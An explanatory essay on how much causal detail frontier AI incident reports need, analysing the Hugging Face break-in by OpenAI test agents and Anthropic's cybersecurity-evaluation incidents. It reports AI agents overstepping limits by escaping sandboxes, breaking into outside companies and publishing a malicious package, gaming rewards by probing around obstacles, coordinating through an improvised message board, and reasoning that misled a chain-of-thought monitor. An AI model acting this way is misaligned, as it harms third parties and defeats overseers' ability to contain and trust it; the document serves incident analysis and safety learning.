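# How much technical detail a frontier AI incident report needs for other developers to learn from it

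## What another developer must be able to do after reading an incident report

A frontier AI incident report describes an event in which one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day caused harm, nearly caused it, or did something serious that nobody had authorised. The company that built the model usually writes the report. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop frontier models, and they train and test them in broadly similar ways. A fault found at one company may therefore already exist, unnoticed, at another. A good report gives the other company a chance to find the fault before it causes a similar incident.

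AI incident reports became a matter of public policy in 2026. That summer, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed six cases in which unreleased models misbehaved during training and evaluation, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot, arguing that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company (*PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, AsiaOne, 2026).

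Current rules do not yet ensure that developers can learn from each other's incidents. Zaheed Kara points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, that the European Union does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, still lists information sharing as future work. The bulletin uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI".

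### Incidents and near misses

For the purpose of learning, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took seriously unauthorised action. A near miss is an event or error that could have led to harm but did not.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The same test would have produced a near miss if a network filter had blocked the model's request to the live website. The model would have made the same attempt, and the filter might have been the only thing that stopped it.

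The State Department processed none of the 20 applications, which makes the case awkward for any definition of an incident that rests on harm alone. The best-known such definition is the OECD's. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an AI incident if it leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm are "AI hazards", a category that includes near misses and probably the 20 unprocessed applications.

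*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, starts from the system's conduct instead. It concerns agents, meaning AI systems that act by themselves through tools such as a web browser. Under its definition, a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines its operator's limits, even if the effects never reach anyone outside. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. A "control near-miss" stops short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The visa forms easily fit the definition of a control incident.

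Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define the terms differently. They use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, and "issue" for a dangerous condition that has not yet affected the outside world, such as an open network connection that no model has used.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions in force and finds that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" excludes near misses. California's SB 53 covers at least one kind of event short of harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Other developers therefore learn of most near misses only if a company volunteers them, even though a near miss can have the same cause as an incident and avoid harm only by luck. Kara recommends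 that mandatory reporting cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

### How developers train and test a model

Much of what a report has to explain happens before the model's release. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many tasks, the model picks up habits that no engineer specified.

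An RL environment is one such task together with its automatic scoring. A typical one might contain broken software for the model to repair and a set of checks, with a high score if all the checks pass. A model that disables the checks instead gets the same score, and if nobody notices, training strengthens that habit too. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

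Developers can often see what happened from the transcript, which records the inputs, actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) from one model run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests. The paper also cites a finding that when developers penalise a model in training for reasoning about reward hacking, the model can learn to hide the behaviour. To judge how far to trust a quoted chain of thought, a reader therefore needs to know whether the developer trained on it.

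A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. It may contain practice websites, copied files and a network connection that leads only to approved addresses. Sandboxes have faults like any other software, and the US agencies advise developers to build their controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit those faults.

Developers also run many tests with some safeguards switched off. A released model is normally trained to refuse dangerous requests and has filters that block certain outputs. Testers learn little about whether a model can break into a network if it refuses to try, so they remove some of these safeguards to measure its underlying capability. Other tests happen before the safeguards exist, because the model is still in training. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the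 US guidance focuses especially on pre-deployment models and models with reduced safeguards. Containment in such tests depends more on the sandbox. A report on a failure there should list which safeguards were off, because outsiders otherwise can't judge whether the released product would behave the same way.

### Who reads a report

Regulators read a report to decide whether a law applies and whether the company acted properly. They need dates, severity and the corrective steps, some of them quickly. The EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. A full technical explanation is of limited use to a regulator that cannot interpret it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where experts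 thought that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the authority to act on it.

People harmed need to know what happened to them, whether it is over, and who is responsible. Responsibility can be hard to establish because one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it. Contracts often prevent these companies from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly blame the others. For the people harmed, a prompt report matters more than a detailed one. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic told the department in early October, and the police complained about the delay. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

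The public needs a plain, honest account with enough detail to judge whether the company has the problem under control. Hoefer adds evaluators, insurers and courts as audiences. Evaluators can then test for behaviour that has actually occurred.

The reason a model acted as it did may be very useful to other developers, while the victim's name and the size of the loss are of little use to them. These developers are easy to overlook, and none of the US agencies' ten practices is devoted to them. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly, so other developers have to rely on what is made public or what government passes on.

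It is hard to write one report that satisfies every reader. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and observed that few pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. For example, an engineer who expects a fine will volunteer less information.

### Three tests of transfer

Other developers can learn from an incident report if it lets them find or prevent the same failure in their own systems. Three tests show whether a report does this.

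1. Checking: the reader can establish whether the same condition exists in its own systems.
2. Predicting: the reader can say under what circumstances the failure would recur.
3. Preventing: the reader can change something that makes a repeat less likely.

Two invented reports describe the same event. The first reads, "During a test in March, an AI model sent 40 false invoices to customers of a real company, whose staff spent two days withdrawing them." The second reads, "An AI model sent 40 false invoices to real customers because the practice mail server had crashed, the sandbox still allowed connections to the live server, and training had rewarded the model for every delivered message, whichever server carried it."

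The first report fails all three tests. Another developer cannot tell from it whether the model misread an ambiguous instruction, a mailing tool was faulty, or an outsider planted the request. The report is still useful to a regulator, who learns the scale and date of the harm, and to the customers, who learn that the invoices were false.

With the second report, an engineer at another company can check their own RL environments for scoring rules that count deliveries without recording the server, and can test whether a live mail server is reachable from inside their own sandbox. The engineer can also predict a recurrence wherever a practice service fails, its live counterpart is still reachable, and the model has learned from a rule of this kind. The report suggests at least three ways to prevent one, which are to close the connection, end the run when the practice server crashes, or correct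 the scoring. All of this assumes that the stated cause is correct. If the scoring rule had nothing to do with the incident, readers will spend their effort on the wrong fix.

A report can also pass one test and fail another. "The incident arose from a flaw in training" names a cause but gives the reader nothing to check. Advice to block all outgoing traffic from sandboxes passes the prevention test, because it would have stopped the invoices. But a developer who follows that advice without knowing about the scoring rule may keep a model with the same habit, and may later release it in a product that needs a live mail server.

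Existing forms do not require enough detail for a report to pass this test. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's template, which has 29 fields. Seven are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Links to the training data or the model are optional, as are the steps to reproduce the event. A company could complete every mandatory field with the first invoice report. But Perset and colleagues wrote the template for policymakers and anyone who wishes to report, and they allow that authorities may want to ask people with privileged access about causes. The European Commission does ask for a likely cause at the start and a definitive one in a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions like this, with little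 guidance and no investigation afterwards, may produce uninformative answers.

### The difficulty with publishing causes

The second invoice report is useful because it describes how a company trained its model and built its sandbox. Real incidents often have causes in these same areas. Ezell and colleagues list training data, human feedback, learning methods, standing instructions to the model and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) among the factors that can make an agent more likely to fail. They also note that public incident databases, which depend on voluntary submissions, usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought.

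In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI explained that changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but may have tipped the model towards flattery when combined. That is enough detail for another developer to learn to test changes together as well as individually, but not enough to learn which feedback signal to look for in its own training.

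Companies have several reasons to stop there. Training methods are commercially valuable. Participants in The Future Society's meeting also named reputational damage, legal liability and worries about competition law, and Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety team. An exact description of a gap in a sandbox may help an attacker while the gap is still open elsewhere. A report may also contain a capability recipe, which is information specific enough to help a reader build a more capable model. For example, a reward that taught a model to push past every obstacle, including the limits of its task, may also have made it good at long, difficult work, so a full explanation of the failure could show other developers how to train that ability.

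## Choosing how deep the causal account must go

An incident usually has several causes, some much closer to the event than others. A report on the 40 false invoices could stop at the crashed mail server or go back to the scoring rule used in training. Going further back usually gives other developers more information they can use, but the evidence tends to get weaker and the details more commercially sensitive.

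### Four levels of cause

Causes fall roughly into four levels, according to their distance from the event.

| Level | What it covers | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | The flaw or malfunction that immediately allowed the event | The practice mail server crashed |
| Test design | The task, the sandbox, and any safeguards that were off or missing | The sandbox allowed connections to the live server |
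| Training | The behaviour that earned high scores | The scoring counted every delivered message |
| Organisation | Decisions about responsibility, warnings and the power to stop a test | Nobody had the job of checking what the sandbox could reach |

Most of these causes are contributing factors, meaning conditions that made the event more likely or worse but did not cause it alone. The crash, for example, would have been harmless if the live server had been unreachable.

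Aviation investigators have long sorted causes in a similar way. Ezell and colleagues cite the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: unsafe acts (such as a pilot's error), the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.

### Factors to look for and records to keep

Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents, with three categories of factor. System factors, such as training data and scaffolding, come from how a developer built the agent and stay the same wherever anyone uses it. Contextual factors are particular to the occasion and include vague instructions, a tool that is down, more access than the agent needs, and false information on a web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the situation. It may overlook or misunderstand an input, choose a bad course of action, or carry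 out a good one badly. The term gives investigators hypotheses to examine and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

The paper applies the categories to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to filter out the instructions, and the contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two errors need different fixes, and the public advisories left out the information needed to tell which one occurred.

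Investigators need records to settle such questions. The framework separates what a developer should include in the incident report from what it should keep and supply on request.

| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning for each component, with timestamps |
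| System documentation | The exact model version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, evaluation results, a log of changes between versions |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, the tool's state before and after, any errors |

For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have access to the model itself, so that they can run the event again.

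How long a company keeps its logs limits how far back it can trace a cause. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents left their first message for one another 68 days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, so 30-day logs would no longer have covered the start of the incident.

An important gap in the framework is that none of its three categories covers the organisation, even though it draws on methods that trace accidents back to organisational practices. An investigator who used only those categories could record that a test had no monitor without asking who chose to run it that way.

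### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, with some safeguards turned off. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that many sandboxes shared.

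According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents had been misusing this service since the spring. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note on the service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that should have been working alone. By 26 May, some had also used it to reach the internet. In early July, their activity overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

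Agents that were stuck on ExploitGym tasks then began searching for the answers, and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that other people had exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

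The agents gained nothing by continuing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had an answer that would have scored. Some had read the public version of the test's scoring code, which also checks how the agent found its answer, and many kept going to satisfy that check. OpenAI's internal version did not include it.

OpenAI (2026) published a short notice of the incident on 21 July and promised a technical report after a review. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were soon asking publicly for more detail. The full report followed five weeks later, on the same day as a separate investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. European law might not have required OpenAI to report, because its duties apply to models on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented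 the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI never put the research model on the market.

### The flaws in the package service

The agents left their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI reported to the software's maker. A developer that uses Artifactory can install the fixes and search its logs for signs of misuse. Details of the flaws themselves are of little use to a developer with a different package service.

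Even at OpenAI, repairing the technical fault did not keep agents off the internet for long. On 5 and 6 July, its engineers blocked the vulnerable paths they knew of, removed a shared credential and brought a rebuilt service online. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service in less than two days. The tasks and the model had not changed, and the monitors were still missing, so the episode is close to a test of fixing only the technical fault. The break-in at Hugging Face came after that repair. If OpenAI's report had ended with a list of flaws, other developers would have learned to make the same kind of repair.

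### Tasks, budgets and missing safeguards

Many security engineers would start with the layout of the sandbox. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) points out that every agent could reach a shared component with network access, and calls this a classic failure of isolation. The lesson applies well beyond Artifactory, since any developer can list the services its sandboxes can reach and check whether each service has a route to the internet and whether one run can leave data there for another to read.

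The choice of tasks mattered too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them before the incident. Its creators had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Comparing 93% with 22% understates the difference between solved and unsolved tasks. Suppose that the agents discussed 100 tasks in all:

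- 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks appeared on the board, which is 47%.
- 7 of the 700 solved tasks appeared on the board, which is 1%.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. The total of 100 is arbitrary because it cancels out: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Since OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

Other developers can run the same check without access to OpenAI's models or ExploitGym. They would list the tasks that none of their models has solved, search transcripts for runs in which an agent probed its sandbox or contacted another run, and compare how often such runs occur on the unsolved tasks and on the rest. Similar rates would suggest that unsolved tasks are not a particular problem in that test. A much higher rate on the unsolved tasks is a good reason to repair or remove them, or to give the agent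 an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is now expanding its use of scoring that rewards a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The ratio alone does not prove that unsolvable tasks caused the behaviour. Agents that get stuck may also work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. Some had reasoning budgets far larger than any available to customers, because the purpose was to measure maximum ability. A developer can separate the two factors by comparing solved and unsolved tasks at the same budget. If the difference mostly disappears, long runs are the bigger problem, and the developer could cap them or watch them more closely.

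These tests also lacked protections that are standard in OpenAI's products: standing instructions to stay within bounds, a second model that can review risky actions before they happen, and filters that block dangerous requests. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's instructions and scaffolding could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

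OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident, so this estimate benefits from hindsight.

Unlike a filter that blocks hacking, a monitor that only watches would not affect the test's scores. Another developer can work out which of its own safeguards need to be off for a test. If the account ended here, that developer could build a much safer test but would have little reason to look at its training runs, where the same behaviour might already be spreading.

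### What training rewarded

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed transcripts from the training and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways that nobody intended. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a high score. Another task called for a social media post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was again rewarded.

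Probing of this kind was especially common when the expected tools were missing or broken, and it became more frequent over a training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept to themselves, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour began with legitimate training in teamwork, where agents did better by sharing work through an official tool.

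Agents on the message board also adopted goals from one another. One agent reasoned that it should not harm an outside company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this was a decision-making error. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so the outcome was not inevitable even for models with this training. OpenAI is now building RL environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

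These findings show other developers where to look. They can pull out high-scoring training runs in which a tool failed, count how many involved actions outside the task, and check whether that count rises as training goes on. This could reveal the problem before any incident. Readers could more easily judge the size of the risk if OpenAI had also said how many of its training tasks were broken. It acknowledges only that some faults are hard to avoid at the scale of its training.

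The sandbox fault and the training problem also made each other worse. The research model was training during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available, so the gap in the sandbox gave it practice in using such gaps. OpenAI closed that gap in July, but agents running the same model then found a new way to leave messages. A developer that discovers a gap in a sandbox should therefore find out which models trained while it was open. An incident report would need to cover both the technical fault and the training to lead readers to that check.

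### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or did not understand why it mattered, and the tests resumed two days later.

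OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the plainer summary it published the same day. The second wording is closer to an admission of fault. It is also more useful to other companies because it implies that their staff should act on similar signals.

Some critics see the organisation as the main cause. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe 64 days of operational failures, from the observation in May to the discovery on 29 July that one last copy of the model was still running. They argue that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. That concern is reasonable for a regulator or a court. Other developers need both organisational and technical explanations, because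 a finding that managers ignored a warning will not help an engineer find the training tasks that reward probing.

The public account also gives the least detail about the organisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from employees. The summary does quote the models at length, but it does not explain what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June. They may have regarded network scanning as normal in a hacking test, been unaware of what colleagues saw in May, or been unsure whether they had the authority to stop the run. Depending on the reason, the remedy would be clearer rules, better communication or more authority. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

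OpenAI's new procedures do give other companies something to copy. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Another company could test its own procedures by having an agent make a harmless but forbidden connection and timing how long it takes someone who can stop the test to find out.

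### The case for stopping earlier

A serious argument against going this deep is that deeper causes are harder to confirm. An engineer can often reproduce a software flaw quickly, while confirming a training cause may require training another model. OpenAI wrote only that the rewarded probing "may have contributed" to what the research model did later. Ezell and colleagues say that scientists have only a preliminary understanding of how some system factors lead to bad behaviour. Organisational causes are also hard to judge, because a missed warning looks much more obvious once everyone knows what followed.

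Deeper causes are also harder to act on. A company can close a network connection in a day, but changing how it trains models may delay its next release. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold.

The deeper causes matter even when containment is good, because containment protects only the test, and a released model keeps the behavior it learned in training. Layered containment is still worthwhile, partly because it also protects against causes that nobody has found yet. Horatau notes that modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, are designed on the assumption that something will eventually break out, so they include further layers to limit the damage. OpenAI has since concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

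Systems safety, a branch of engineering that developed in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing, offers a broader answer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three of its methods to a hypothetical but typical frontier developer. The paper explains that tracing an accident to a failed component can miss dangers that arise when every component is working. The original message board in the Hugging Face case is an example. OpenAI had given the agents credentials for the package service, and the agents used them to leave notes without exploiting any flaw. A report that covered only faults would omit the board, even though it let agents pool everything they found.

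One of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes an organisation as a set of controllers, which may be people, teams or programs. Each controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the results, and the analyst looks for situations in which its actions would be unsafe. The method is meant for predicting accidents, but it also fits the events of early July. The controllers were the leaders of the incident response, and the unsafe action was letting the tests resume. Their feedback included clear signs of a compromise but not the significance of the message board. Nobody can prove what those leaders would have decided with better information, but other companies can check whether they lack the same line of communication.

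The second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in daily work can gradually weaken a safeguard without any single failure. The third, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, looks for gaps in a plan. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to a plan they had assembled from developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws, and found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points. The plan named no person or team responsible for four important actions, including reporting incidents and authorizing a pause or restriction on a model. Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but their public documents don't show whether they have.

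Two analysts using these methods could still study the same material and identify different hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues accept. In their view, the methods make such judgements auditable because each step can be inspected. Incident reports can make their causal judgements auditable too by giving the evidence for each proposed cause, the writer's confidence in it, and any explanation the investigators did not examine. Readers can then decide whether a tentative finding that training caused the incident justifies searching old transcripts, which takes far fewer resources than retraining a model.

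A report should trace each cause back until another step would give other developers nothing new to check. For the probing behaviour in the Hugging Face case, that means going back to the training tasks that rewarded it. For the missed warnings, it means explaining what the staff knew and who could stop the tests. A remark that the company faced commercial pressure, even if true, would not by itself give an engineer anything to look for.

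The first report on an incident often cannot go this deep. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company initially saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later understood that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An early report should therefore state which levels the investigators have not yet examined, so that readers do not mistake the first fault found for the whole explanation.

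## Testing a causal claim before publishing it

Publishing a wrong cause can do more damage than publishing none, because a developer who reads a plausible explanation may fix that problem and stop looking for the actual cause. In July 2026, Anthropic published a diagnosis of three incidents involving its own models, then withdrew it almost six weeks later.

### Anthropic's July diagnosis

OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs. It found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, which requires breaking into a practice computer and retrieving hidden data. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in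 an outside firm's test environment had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the data, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
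- An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for alternatives and broke into a real company's systems. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment means a model reliably acts as its developer intends. On this account, the models accepted what the prompt said and mistook real systems for parts of a simulation. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the newest model had stopped by itself, but it warned against comparing models on the basis of three incidents.

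A developer who accepted this explanation would check its network connections and write clearer prompts. Both are worth doing, and Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the developer would have little reason to examine how its models weigh evidence, or to doubt a monitor that reads their chain of thought. Anthropic later tried one such monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it classified the others as harmless based on the model's claims that everything was simulated. When the same monitor wasn't shown the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%.

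### The September reassessment

On 9 September, Anthropic replaced its diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now reported two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

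Anthropic already had some reason for doubt. In its system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests, it had reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions and that its internal activity indicated awareness that they were transgressive.

The July search also missed a set of runs that had internet access. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked them. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while preparing material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

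Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Claude may have misjudged some transcripts, so the result is good evidence that such incidents were rare but cannot rule out another. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few companies could repeat the search.

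### Reading the model's reasoning

An investigator usually starts by reading the transcript and comparing each action with the chain of thought before it. The Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic found that, in its reasoning, the model treated incoming evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real 27% of the time. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three places. In one, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

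A transcript may not contain the real reason for a model's action, and a belief the model states may be an excuse. A simple check is to show the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems, so the model could recognise the signs of a real system, and something in the run led it to read them differently. Bias could explain the difference, but some of it could also come from reasonable trust in the prompt, which said there was no internet access and which the fresh copies had not seen.

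### Asking follow-up questions

The investigator can also cut the transcript at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and collect many answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at different points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Signs that the model was on the real internet had accumulated in the meantime, so the evidence alone cannot explain the drop.

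The models' answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its operators would not read the reply, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Opus 4.7's answers included a claim of authorisation to attack the real company 75% of the time. When the investigators then asked who had given that authorisation, every answer included an admission that there was none.

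Investigators who ask a model why it acted as it did should word the question in several ways and publish each wording with its answer. Even if the answers agree, they are explanations given after the event and may not identify what caused the action.

### Rerunning the incident with altered evidence

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the model's actions change. The investigator picks a moment just before a harmful action, keeps the transcript up to that point, edits one piece of evidence, and lets the model continue many times. Another model simulates the responses from websites and tools, so the reruns cannot harm anyone. The investigator compares how often the model takes the action with and without the edit.

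Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief that the internet wasn't real had been the main cause, the second share should have fallen.

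The July explanation was partly right, though. In reruns where Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Reruns also undermined the most hopeful finding from July. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). The figure could be much lower if a model that continues past the first ten actions tends to keep going, and Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

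The method has two weaknesses. An edited transcript can look unnatural, and it still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more. Anthropic found evidence of the second when it reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when three turns came between them.

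Investigators also need a neutral edit for comparison, because an edit may have some effect regardless of its content. When Anthropic started the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, the model stopped in 14% of reruns instead of 5.5%.

### Reality and permission in the Opus 4.7 incident

Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company. Anthropic therefore wanted to know whether the model would respond to stronger signs that the company was real, or to signs that the model had no permission to attack. Anthropic reran the transcript under four conditions and counted how often the model acted against the company's systems.

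| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

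All of these percentages fit 48 reruns per condition. If there were 48, the model acted against the company in 33 reruns with no change, 32 with the registration record, 11 with the notice and none with the operator's note. The difference of one rerun with the record could easily be chance. The notice reduced the total by 22 reruns, and it cut the more serious actions from ten reruns to one.

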